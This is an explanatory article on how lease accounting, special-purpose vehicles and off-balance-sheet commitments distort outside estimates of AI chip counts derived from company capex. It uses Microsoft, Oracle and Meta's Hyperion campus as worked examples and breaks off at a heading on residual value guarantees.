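# Off-balance-sheet financing, leases and circular deals in AI computing, and how they distort outside estimates of compute

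## How outsiders estimate AI compute from company spending

Compute is the processing power that AI developers use to train models, run experiments and serve finished models to customers. It comes from AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. Few developers publish how many chips they have, so outsiders estimate the number. One common method uses company spending, because companies listed on a stock exchange must report what they spend on buildings and equipment, and chips make up a large part of the total. The method works tolerably well when the companies that use the chips also buy them. Since 2024, much of the spending has moved into leases, companies created for a single project, loans secured on chips, and deals in which a supplier funds its own customer. Each of these changes what appears in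 public accounts, and therefore changes the estimate.

People want estimates of AI compute because it is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on the industry, considers the growth of training runs and of total research capacity crucial to better models. Governments also care who holds the compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, which bears on whether American limits on chip exports work. That share excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad, so even this comparison depends on which chips are counted.

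Developers rarely disclose which chips they have available, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), so researchers use proxies such as electrical power and spending. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years.

### What company accounts record

A company's balance sheet lists what it owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single date. Its cash flow statement covers a period, usually a quarter or a year, and includes the money paid for property and equipment, called capital expenditure, or capex. When a company buys a server for cash, it records the price as capex for that quarter and adds the server to its assets, then writes down the server's value over the years it expects to use it. If the company borrows to buy the server, it also records the debt as a liability.

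Rent and cloud bills appear on the income statement as running costs, so they add nothing to capex, however many chips the money pays for.

The footnotes to these statements explain the main figures and disclose much that the figures omit, such as payments promised under long contracts, the terms of loans, and guarantees given to others. These disclosures are mostly in dollars and seldom include the number of chips.

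Suppose a developer signs a binding contract to buy $5 billion of cloud computing over five years. Until the provider delivers the service, accountants generally treat the contract as an exchange of promises, so the developer's balance sheet shows neither the computers nor the $5 billion obligation. The obligation appears in a footnote, if at all. This accounting is proper. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School writes in a draft paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), that such structures let firms expand while keeping their balance sheets flexible, but make it harder to see where the risk ends up.

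News reports usually give a company's capital expenditure (capex). *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Converting such a figure into a number of chips takes several steps.

### From capex to chips

The calculation fits on one line:

H = (K × s ÷ p) × h

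K is reported capex for the period, s is the share of it spent on AI chips and the servers that house them, and p is the price per chip. The part in brackets is the number of chips. Multiplying it by h, the rated speed of one chip relative to an Nvidia H100, gives H, the compute added in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI calculates h by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion a second. If a company buys several kinds of chip, the estimator splits the hardware spending among them, does the calculation for each and adds the results.

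An imaginary company spends $10 billion in a year on new AI data centers, owns everything in them and runs only its own models there. It fills them with Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. That makes the hardware share, s, about 68%. Van Nieuwerburgh finds nearly the same split for a 200-megawatt campus costing about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the facility and $0.4 billion on power infrastructure. So roughly $6.8 billion of the $10 billion pays for hardware.

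The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, prices a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. At $47,000 each, the company buys about 145,000 chips. Each counts as 2.53 H100e, so the year's spending adds about 367,000 H100e. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the hardware budget also covers storage and networking outside the racks.

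A common mistake at this step is to divide spending by a price that doesn't cover the same equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 per GB200 chip, excluding the rest of the rack. Dividing the whole hardware budget by $37,000 gives about 184,000 chips, a quarter too many, because the budget includes equipment that the price leaves out.

Prices also go out of date quickly. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles servers, put a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, at about $9.1 million. An estimator who applied the GB200 price to those purchases would count about 2.7 times as many racks as were bought. Large buyers also pay less. Epoch AI calculates that if hyperscalers make up half the market and get a discount of 5% to 10%, they receive 1.03 to 1.06 times as many chips per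 dollar as the average price implies. The ratio is (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d), where h is their share of the market and d is the discount.

Nvidia offers the best test of the price step, because it reports its revenue every quarter and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed some shipment totals. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 3 million chips of the Blackwell generation (which includes the GB200) outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model, which uses revenue and prices, gave 2.54 million. An error of about 15% is therefore quite possible even when the starting figure is reliable and the seller is well documented.

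The share, s, is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because no hyperscaler discloses how much of its capex goes to AI chips. If Microsoft had spent its entire $45.2 billion on AI data centers like those of the imaginary company, about $31 billion would have bought hardware. If the share were 30%, a figure that comes up again below, hardware spending would be less than $14 billion, so the same reported capex can give estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

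The result is an estimate of what the company added to its fleet in one period. To estimate the whole fleet, outsiders have to add up several years of additions and subtract the chips the company has retired. A chip's working life is probably between three and six years.

### Epoch AI's capex check

Because of these difficulties, Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates on the seller's revenue rather than the buyers' capex. Nvidia said through most of 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-center revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how purchases are split among them. Epoch AI used those estimates to put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's 2024 data-center revenue at about 21%, Meta's at about 11%, and Amazon's and Google's at about 8% each.

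Capex then serves as a check. Multiplying a company's share by Nvidia's data-center revenue gives its implied spending with Nvidia, and dividing that by the company's capex gives a ratio that should look plausible over time. Epoch AI did this for Meta and Microsoft, which both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. The ratio rose quickly through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024, as one would expect while AI took up more of their budgets.

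If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen, even though its total capex grew fast that year, presumably because of AI. A share of 13% to 14% made that fraction rise slightly instead, so Epoch AI settled on about 13%. Epoch AI treats $10 billion as about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, which implies a total of about $200 billion. On that basis, an 11% share would be $22 billion, or 31% of Meta's $72 billion capex that year, and a 13% share would be $26 billion, or 36%.

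The adjustment is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about which way the ratio should move. If a company puts up buildings a year before it fills them, for example, the ratio could fall without anything being wrong. Epoch AI also estimated Nvidia purchases from capex, much as in the formula above. For 2025, this gave point estimates of about 11% of Nvidia's revenue for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, compared with the 13% and 21% it adopted. It considers the two approaches consistent. The differences show that capex can determine a company's share of Nvidia's revenue to within two or three percentage points. For Meta, two points is about 15% of its Nvidia purchases.

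The one outside data point is Meta's statement in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the H100 and its relatives) that year. That would have been 12.5% of the roughly 2.7 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold. Meta never confirmed that it bought them.

Oracle needs a separate correction because it leases its buildings and spends most of its capex on equipment. Google and Amazon are even harder to estimate. Amazon has the largest capex of any hyperscaler, but a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Both companies also design their own AI chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and neither publishes what it spends on them. Google's capex in 2025 was about $90 billion, $18 billion more than Meta's. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $12 billion to $13 billion for TPU chips alone, and several times that including the data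 centers around them. Google could therefore outspend Meta by a wide margin and still buy less from Nvidia. This is consistent with analysts' reports, but it doesn't tightly constrain estimates of Google's Nvidia purchases.

The price step also fails for these companies. Google and Amazon get their chips from manufacturing partners at close to production cost, without Nvidia's profit margin. On Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much rated performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, and a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200 bought 1.8 times as much. The estimate for each dollar of Google's hardware budget therefore differs by a factor of more than three depending on whether it went to the TPU v6e or the GB200, and an outsider does not know how Google divides the budget. Epoch AI is most confident in its chip estimates for Nvidia and least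 confident in those for Amazon's Trainium.

### Chips sold, chips owned and chips used

These estimates cover purchases, but someone who asks how much compute a company "has" may mean something else. Epoch AI separately counts the chips vendors have sold, the chips each company owns, and the chips each AI developer uses.

Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but some were not yet running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may then take weeks or months to reach a working data center. About 16 million H100e were in operation at that date if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

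The five hyperscalers held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone held around 5 million H100e. To assign ownership, Epoch AI tries to identify which company controls the chips and does not apply a strict legal or financial test. It credits some data centers to a technology company even where outside investors own part of them through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle. Chips that a developer rents count toward the cloud company that rents them out. Epoch AI warns against using the figures for financial analysis.

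For use, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e, median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
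| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, well under half of the 16 million that were probably running. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the compute they used and rented it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google, by contrast, owned about three times as much as its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used. The rest went to cloud customers and to other work such as recommendation systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, more than twice what its laboratory used, but still began renting more from cloud companies in late 2025. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the one large independent developer that owned most of its compute. In 2026 it agreed to rent out an entire data center, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

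The capex formula measures what a company buys. It reflects what the company uses only if the company that runs the chips also reports buying them. This used to be largely true of the large cloud companies, which, Van Nieuwerburgh notes, tended to own and operate much of their infrastructure, but it is becoming less so. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, forecasts that funding for AI investment will shift from operating cash flow to debt, with a fast-growing share from private lenders. Morgan Stanley, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, expects outside capital to pay for more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers will need for additional computing between 2025 and 2028.

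Borrowing alone does not distort the estimate, because a company that buys chips with a loan still reports the capex. The estimate goes wrong when a company uses assets that someone else owns. OpenAI, for example, rents nearly everything, so K and the resulting estimate are both close to zero, whereas Epoch AI derives a figure of 1.74 million H100e from OpenAI's power capacity. An outsider who credited Google DeepMind with everything its parent had bought would instead overstate its compute about threefold.

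## How leases enter company accounts

Hyperscalers that lease data centers often lease only the building, with its power and cooling, and buy their own chips. The chips count as capex, but whether the building does depends on how accountants classify the lease. Two companies with the same number of chips can therefore report quite different capex.

### Five arrangements for the same data center

American companies account for leases under a standard known as ASC 842. A contract counts as a lease if it gives the customer control of an identifiable asset for a period of time, which means that the customer gets nearly all the benefit from the asset and decides how to use it. The standard then separates finance leases, which resemble buying the asset on credit, from operating leases, which resemble renting it. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of these tests:

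- The tenant will own the asset when the lease ends.
- The tenant has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease runs for most of the asset's remaining life, which many companies read as 75%.
- The payments, discounted to today's value, come to nearly all the asset is worth, which many read as 90%.
- The asset is so specialized that the landlord would have no other use for it.

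Suppose a developer wants a data center with 400 megawatts (MW) of IT power. At Epoch AI's typical costs, given above, the computing hardware would cost $12 billion and the shell $5.6 billion. Suppose also that a landlord offers the shell for 15 years at $1.6 million per megawatt per year. This assumed rent comes to $640 million a year, about 11% of the cost of the shell, and $9.6 billion over the whole lease.

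| Arrangement | Capex, if the company counts finance leases | Balance sheet | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys shell and hardware | $17.6 billion, as it takes delivery | Property worth $17.6 billion | Orders not yet delivered |
| Finance lease on shell, buys hardware | $18.9 billion, of which $6.9 billion at handover | Property worth $18.9 billion, lease debt of $6.9 billion | Rent due in each future year |
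| Operating lease on shell, buys hardware | $12 billion, all for hardware | Hardware, plus a $6.9 billion right to use the shell and a matching liability | Rent due in each future year |
| Lease signed, shell not yet handed over | Nothing | Nothing | $9.6 billion of future rent |
| Cloud service contract | Nothing | Little or nothing before the service begins | Sometimes a purchase commitment in dollars |

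The $6.9 billion is the present value of 15 years of rent at 4.5%, the average discount rate on the finance leases in Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. The full amount enters the accounts on the day the lease begins, when the developer has paid little or no rent. It exceeds the cost of the shell because the rent also covers the landlord's financing and profit.

An operating lease puts almost the same asset and liability on the balance sheet as a finance lease, but the asset is listed separately from property. Most listed American companies have had to report operating leases this way since 2019, so one that has begun is no longer off-balance-sheet in the strict sense. The leased building still never counts as capex. Microsoft reported $24.2 billion of operating lease assets in June 2026. It also held $67.3 billion of assets under finance leases, which it includes in property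 and equipment with the assets it owns.

A lease enters the tenant's balance sheet only when it commences, on the day the landlord makes the asset available. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), a guide on the investment site Second Order, gives the example of a lease signed in 2026 for a data hall that opens in 2029. Until the hall opens, the tenant reports the lease only in a footnote, which gives the undiscounted sum of all future payments.

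A cloud contract usually falls outside ASC 842 because the provider chooses which machines do the work and can replace them, so the customer controls no identifiable asset. But if the contract reserves a particular cluster for one customer, it may contain a lease, and the same computing power can then appear on the customer's balance sheet. An outsider who has not seen the contract often can't tell which treatment applies.

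The capex formula gives different answers for the four arrangements that deliver a working data center, even though the chips are the same. If an estimator assumes that 68% of capex pays for hardware, the estimate is correct for the outright purchase, about 7% too high for the finance lease, about a third too low for the operating lease, and zero for the cloud contract.

Most countries outside the United States follow an international standard, IFRS 16, which removes the distinction between finance and operating leases for tenants. With exceptions for short leases and cheap items, tenants treat every lease much as ASC 842 treats a finance lease. American and foreign tenants therefore have fairly similar balance sheets, but their profit figures differ because foreign tenants report depreciation and interest where American ones may report rent. Under both standards, tenants record a lease on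 the balance sheet only once it commences. Neither standard requires companies to include leases in the capex they quote to investors.

### Why quoted capex figures can't simply be added

Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July results call that its capex includes finance leases and excludes operating leases. It reported $41 billion of capex for the quarter to June, which combined $35.8 billion of cash paid for property and equipment with $5.6 billion of new finance leases. These add up to slightly more than the total because Microsoft doesn't always pay for equipment in the quarter it receives it.

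Other hyperscalers define capex differently. In its 2025 results, Meta included in capex the principal payments on finance leases, which are the part of that year's payments that reduced the lease debt. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, reported the cash they paid for property and equipment, which leaves out finance leases. Amazon also subtracted money from asset sales and incentives.

Microsoft's leases show how much the choice of capex definition matters. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft took on $24.6 billion of assets under finance leases and repaid $3.1 billion of principal on all its finance leases. Its finance leases would add $24.6 billion to the year's capex on Microsoft's definition, $3.1 billion on Meta's, and nothing on Alphabet's. The $21.5 billion gap between the first two is more than half the capex Microsoft quoted for the whole April–June quarter.

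Totals across companies include these differences unless the compiler adjusts for them. The rating agency KBRA, in *AI Credit*, puts the capex of seven companies at $574 billion through June 2026, up from about $243 billion at the end of 2024. That growth is far too large for lease accounting to explain, but lease accounting could easily throw off a comparison between two of the seven companies by 10% or more. Totals can also count a building twice. If a property company builds a data center and Microsoft takes it on a finance lease, the construction cost appears in the property company's capex and the value of the lease appears in Microsoft's. Companies' fiscal years also differ, with Microsoft's ending in June and Oracle's in May.

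A single company's figures may not be comparable over time either. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the period over which it expects to use its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, so a lease of a given length now covers a smaller share of a building's expected life. Under the commonly used 75% threshold, a lease on a new building must now run for almost 19 years to count as a finance lease, up from just over 11. Unless it met another test, the 15-year lease in the example above would become an operating lease, and $6.9 billion would drop out of capex.

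The accounting change reduced Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Because the change took effect in July, the whole $15 billion reduction must fall in the second half of the year, and the effect over a full year could be about twice as large. An estimator who still assumed that two thirds of capex pays for hardware would have wrongly cut $10 billion of hardware from the forecast, or more than 200,000 GB200 chips at $47,000 each.

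The change also makes Microsoft's disclosures about its spending mix harder to interpret. Roughly two thirds of capex in the June quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The Chinese news agency 财联社, in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), reports that the share reached about 75% in the September quarter, up from 50% a year earlier, and interprets this as a shift towards infrastructure that quickly earns revenue. The accounting change probably explains some of the increase. If Microsoft had treated all $5.6 billion of its June-quarter finance leases, which were mainly for large data-center sites, as operating leases, the short-lived share that quarter would have been about 77% with the same purchases.

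Multiplying the short-lived share by total capex avoids most of this problem, because processors stay in capex however Microsoft classifies its buildings. Short-lived spending rose roughly 24%, from about $27 billion in the June quarter to about $34 billion in the September quarter, while total capex rose by only 10%. The faster growth rate is more useful for counting chips, but it still overstates the growth in compute because the September spending included higher prices for memory and storage, according to *微软最新财报出炉*, a report in the Chinese business press (陆, 2026). Short-lived assets also include ordinary servers that do no AI work.

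### Oracle, which leases its buildings and buys the equipment

Oracle is the clearest example of a company whose capex covers different things from its rivals'. According to an earnings call quoted by Epoch AI, the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment that earns revenue. Oracle leases the land, buildings and power, and starts paying for them only when the landlord delivers a completed data center. It therefore buys more computing hardware per dollar of capex than Meta does.

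Oracle's capex was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, compared with $11 billion in 2024 and about $7 billion in both 2022 and 2023. Financial analysts had published little on its purchases from Nvidia, so Epoch AI first estimated Oracle's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue by comparing its capex with Meta's. Oracle's capex was about half of Meta's, and Meta accounted for 13% of that revenue, which puts Oracle's share at a little over 6%. A comparison with Microsoft's capex gives a similar result, and Epoch AI rounds the estimate to 6%.

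That comparison is fair only if Oracle and Meta spend the same fraction of their capex on hardware. If Oracle spends 90% and Meta spends 68%, the typical share for a company that pays for its own buildings, Oracle's estimated share of Nvidia's revenue rises from 6% to 7.9% (6% × 0.90 ÷ 0.68). Epoch AI settled on 7–8% by judgment, without doing this calculation. The full correction may be too large, because Oracle has told investors that AI accounts for only part of the growth in its cloud business, and Meta also leases some of its data centers, which raises the hardware share of its own capex.

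Nvidia's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the correction of one or two percentage points adds $2 billion to $4 billion to Oracle's estimated purchases. At Nvidia's price of roughly $37,000 per GB200 chip, that would be about 50,000 to 110,000 chips. The correction raises Oracle's estimate by between a sixth and a third, but it matters little for the industry as a whole.

Oracle's largest project provides a rough check on the 7–8% share. Epoch AI estimates that the data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025. The share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of that year, so about half would have gone to Abilene. That is plausible for a company with one dominant AI customer and several others, but a share of 6% or 9% would also give a plausible result.

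Press reports about the Abilene site show why it matters to count buildings and equipment separately. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips there, or $100,000 per chip. That is more than twice the usual price of a chip with its rack and networking. Epoch AI suggests the $40 billion might cover a later expansion or include things other than computing equipment, and notes that Oracle's capex was too small to pay for that much Nvidia hardware at one site.

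### Leases that have not begun

Oracle's signed leases are a poor measure of the compute it has now. Epoch AI, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Oracle took on more American data-center leases than any other company between November 2023 and January 2025, totaling over 2 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI adds that these were commitments to sites, not finished data centers. All five hyperscalers have since signed such leases on a much larger scale.

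The rating agency Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), added up the leases of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle from their filings at the end of 2025. It found $969 billion of future payments, without discounting:

| Lease commitments at five hyperscalers | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating leases that had begun | $172 billion | $202 billion |
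| Finance leases that had begun | $62 billion | $105 billion |
| Leases not yet commenced | $231 billion | $662 billion |

Nearly all the growth was in leases that had not yet begun. By the end of 2025, the payments due under these leases exceeded the companies' combined debt as Moody's measures it. Moody's acknowledges that this comparison somewhat exaggerates the burden, because debt is stated at today's value and the lease payments are spread over many years.

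The total has roughly doubled since then. Sean calculates from the latest filings in November 2026 that the same five companies had about $1.3 trillion of leases that had not yet started. Meta's commitments grew by 27.5% in one quarter and Alphabet's by 53.2%. Separately from its own leases, Alphabet has promised to cover $48.0 billion of other companies' data-center rent if they default, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026).

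Microsoft's commitments to leases that had not yet started rose especially fast, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion a year later, according to its annual reports. More than half of the increase came in the last three months of that period, when Microsoft added $132.5 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high*. Most of the leases are for data centers.

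The two annual figures may not cover exactly the same things. The 2026 report says some of the arrangements depend on contractual conditions that have yet to be met, while the 2025 lease note doesn't mention such conditions. BTW Media, a technology news site, points out that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how much of the $329.1 billion is conditional, where the sites are, how much power they will have or how much will start in each year.

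A 3.5-fold rise in Microsoft's lease commitments doesn't imply a 3.5-fold rise in leased capacity, because the leases in the June 2026 report start over seven fiscal years, from 2027 to 2033. Spread evenly, $329.1 billion would be about $47 billion a year, or perhaps $35 billion at present value, judging by how much discounting reduces Microsoft's existing finance leases. That is only about a fifth more than the $29.2 billion of assets Microsoft recorded from leases in the year to June 2026. This comparison is rough, since the leases are unlikely to start at an even rate and Microsoft will sign more.

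Some published totals are larger because they cover more than leases. The financial news service 9fin counts $2.7 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, about twice Sean's figure. Its total includes Nvidia and SpaceX, and it covers binding supply orders as well as leases that have not begun. If those orders are for chips, they will be recorded as capex on delivery, so adding the $2.7 trillion to capex forecasts would count the same chips twice.

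Even a total confined to leases is a poor measure of compute. Most of the buildings are under construction or close to starting, and Moody's expects that tenants won't take control of some of them for two to three years. Tenants generally won't buy the chips for a building until they control it. Some of the money will also pay for things other than AI data centers. Meta's figure includes energy-related and network infrastructure, according to Sean. Microsoft describes its leases as "primarily for datacenters", which could include other property and data centers that run ordinary cloud services. Amazon reports one figure for all its leases not yet commenced, which may include warehouses.

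The footnotes are more useful as a guide to later chip purchases. A company that has signed a lease for a large data center shell will probably want to fill it soon after handover, so the lease start dates indicate when its hardware spending might rise. The chips will appear in its own capex if it buys them, and in another company's if it rents them.

### From rent to megawatts

Turning a lease commitment into computing capacity requires two figures that the footnotes rarely give, the annual rent per megawatt and the length of the lease:

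megawatts = total commitment ÷ (annual rent per megawatt × years)

In the example at the start of this section, $9.6 billion ÷ ($1.6 million × 15) gives the original 400 MW. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 864 H100e per megawatt of IT power in March 2026, so 400 MW of similar equipment would provide about 346,000 H100e. An outsider who knew only the $9.6 billion would get 300 MW if they guessed a 20-year lease, or 600 MW if they guessed ten years.

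The same calculation for Microsoft's $329.1 billion depends heavily on the lease length. At the assumed rent of $1.6 million, that sum would cover 10.3 GW if the average lease ran for 20 years, 13.7 GW at 15 years and 20.6 GW at ten. All three averages are consistent with the filing, which gives terms of between one and 20 years. For comparison, Microsoft said it added about 1 GW of capacity of all kinds in the June quarter. The lease total is evidence that Microsoft plans to keep expanding at about that pace or faster for several years, but it isn't enough to estimate the number of gigawatts to within a factor of two.

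The price per megawatt is much higher when the provider supplies the chips as well. In *Adding It Up*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used company filings to calculate yearly prices for five-year contracts for computing capacity. IREN, a neocloud, gets $9.7 million per megawatt per year from Microsoft and $18.2 million to $18.7 million from Nvidia. Both prices are many times the $1.6 million assumed for a shell, mainly because IREN has to recover the cost of the chips within a few years.

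| What $1 billion of total commitment buys | Price per MW per year | Years | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | $1.6 million (assumed) | 15 | 42 MW |
| Capacity with chips, IREN to Microsoft | $9.7 million | 5 | 21 MW |
| Capacity with chips, IREN to Nvidia | up to $18.7 million | 5 | 11 MW |

An outsider therefore has to know what a contract includes before converting its value into megawatts. Applying the shell price to the Microsoft contract over its correct five-year term would overstate the capacity about sixfold. Short contracts cost even more per megawatt. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave disclosed about $40 million per megawatt per year for terms of three to six months. An outsider also has to check how a company defines a megawatt, since some companies report IT power and others report the power of the whole site, including cooling.

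The length of a lease is partly a matter of judgment. American data-center leases have historically run for 10 to 15 years, but Moody's finds that AI is leading companies to sign shorter ones with options to renew, to match chips that typically last four to six years. A company counts the renewal years only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. A tenant that will decide years from now whether to refill a building with new chips can honestly put the probability lower. If it signs for four years with options to extend to 20, the footnote will show about a fifth of the rent it may eventually pay. An analyst who divides that amount by a typical 15-year term to estimate annual rent would then understate the building's power almost fourfold. Landlords and their lenders accept such short terms partly because the tenant often adds a residual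 value guarantee, which can also stay off the balance sheet.

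## Special-purpose vehicles that own data-center campuses

Meta will rent its Hyperion campus in Louisiana on leases of just four years from a joint venture with two owners. Meta owns a fifth of the venture, and outside investors supply most of its money. Hyperion is unusually well documented for a deal of this kind because Meta describes it in its filings and the rating agency S&P publicly rated the debt behind it.

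### How the money moves

In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%, according to Meta (2025). The owners agreed to split the development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions, so Meta's share is about $5.4 billion.

Meta transferred land and unfinished construction to the venture, Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. The announcement put no value on the land and construction, but the ownership split implies one. If $7 billion corresponds to 80% of the venture, Meta's 20% was worth $1.75 billion, close to the $1.83 billion at which Meta (2026) valued the stake at the end of 2025. Adding the $3 billion that Meta received gives roughly $4.75 billion for the land and construction. Meta's capex presumably already included most of that amount, so an outsider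 who adds the whole $27 billion to Meta's past capex probably counts that part twice.

Blue Owl raised money for its side of the deal through Beignet Investor, an SPV that issued $27.3 billion of notes to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors. The notes mature in about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). S&P Global Ratings rates them A+, well within investment grade (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, webinar, 2025). S&P describes the debt as financing Beignet's partnership with Meta, so the borrower and the campus owner appear to be separate companies.

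The notes exceed Blue Owl's share of the development costs by $5.7 billion. Much of the difference probably covers interest during construction, because Meta pays no rent until 2029. At an assumed 6.5%, interest from October 2025 to the start of 2029 would come to about $5.8 billion. The size of the debt is therefore not a reliable measure even of what the buildings cost.

While construction continues, Meta records its contributions as purchases of an investment, not as capex. In the first quarter of 2026, the recorded value of its stake in the Hyperion venture rose by $0.54 billion to $2.37 billion, and Meta reported spending almost exactly that amount, $544 million, on stakes in private companies. If all of it went to Hyperion and Blue Owl contributed in proportion to its stake, the venture received about $2.7 billion. Meta's own capex for the quarter, including principal payments on finance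 leases, was $19.8 billion. If Meta had built the campus alone, its capex would have been about 14% higher without it buying any more chips.

The effect is smaller for the full year. Meta (2026) expected 2026 capex of $130 billion to $145 billion, and construction at the first-quarter pace would equal about 8% of that.

Once the buildings are ready, Meta will rent all of them under operating leases, which it can extend to a total of 20 years. The rent for the first four years totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. S&P puts the campus's capacity at 2.064 GW, so Meta will pay about $1.5 million per megawatt per year, close to the $1.6 million assumed for a shell in the previous section. The rent is the venture's main income, and the noteholders depend on it for repayment.

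### What the vehicle owns

Meta describes the $27 billion as the cost of "the buildings and long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". Servers are not on the list, and the leases cover the use of properties on the campus.

The cost also suggests that the venture's $27 billion budget excludes computing hardware. For a 2.064 GW campus, that budget is about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's typical figure of $14 billion for everything except computing hardware. Filling the campus with hardware at Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt would cost another $62 billion, far more than the budget could cover. However, "connectivity" could include some network equipment that other estimates count as hardware.

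Neither document states outright who will own the servers. Meta usually buys its own. In March 2026 it held servers and network equipment that had cost $106.0 billion, $7.9 billion more than three months earlier. But it also rents computing capacity from cloud companies, and it could finance Hyperion's chips through another vehicle.

If Meta buys the servers, the $62 billion will enter its capex as they arrive, probably from around 2029. With equipment like Abilene's, which has about 864 H100e per megawatt of IT power, the campus would hold about 1.8 million H100e. That is more than three quarters of the compute Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2025. Chips bought in 2029 will probably be faster, so the total could be much higher. It would be lower if the 2.064 GW includes cooling and other building loads.

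Meta's capex therefore excludes the cost of the shell, apart from what Meta spent before the deal, but still includes the cost of the servers. As with any shell on an operating lease, an estimator who assumes that 68% of capex pays for hardware would miss about a third of the chips.

The opposite mistake is to treat the notes as spending on AI computing. Applying the same 68% to $27.3 billion, at $47,000 per chip, gives about 395,000 GB200 chips that the notes did not pay for. An estimator who also counts Meta's server purchases will greatly overstate the campus's compute.

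Outsiders also lose some advance warning, because a company that builds its own campus usually reports construction spending well before it buys the chips. For Hyperion, they can instead use the lease start dates, the announced capacity and the quarterly change in the value of Meta's stake. These are arguably more informative than ordinary capex, which is not broken down by site, but they are available only because Meta chose or was required to describe this venture separately.

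Meta's server figures help outsiders estimate its compute once the equipment is running. Before then, the cost may be recorded under construction in progress, which stood at $61.0 billion in March 2026 and combines data centers, networks and servers. The server total also falls when Meta retires old machines, so its increase over a quarter is less than the cost of the servers Meta installed.

The lease footnote is harder to use because Hyperion's initial lease term is only four years. At $1.6 million per megawatt per year, its $12.31 billion lease commitment implies 1,923 MW over four years, which is within 7% of S&P's figure. Assuming a typical 15-year term would give only 513 MW. In March 2026, Meta had $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet commenced. If that total includes Hyperion, a campus of more than 2 GW accounts for less than 7% of it.

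### The residual value guarantee

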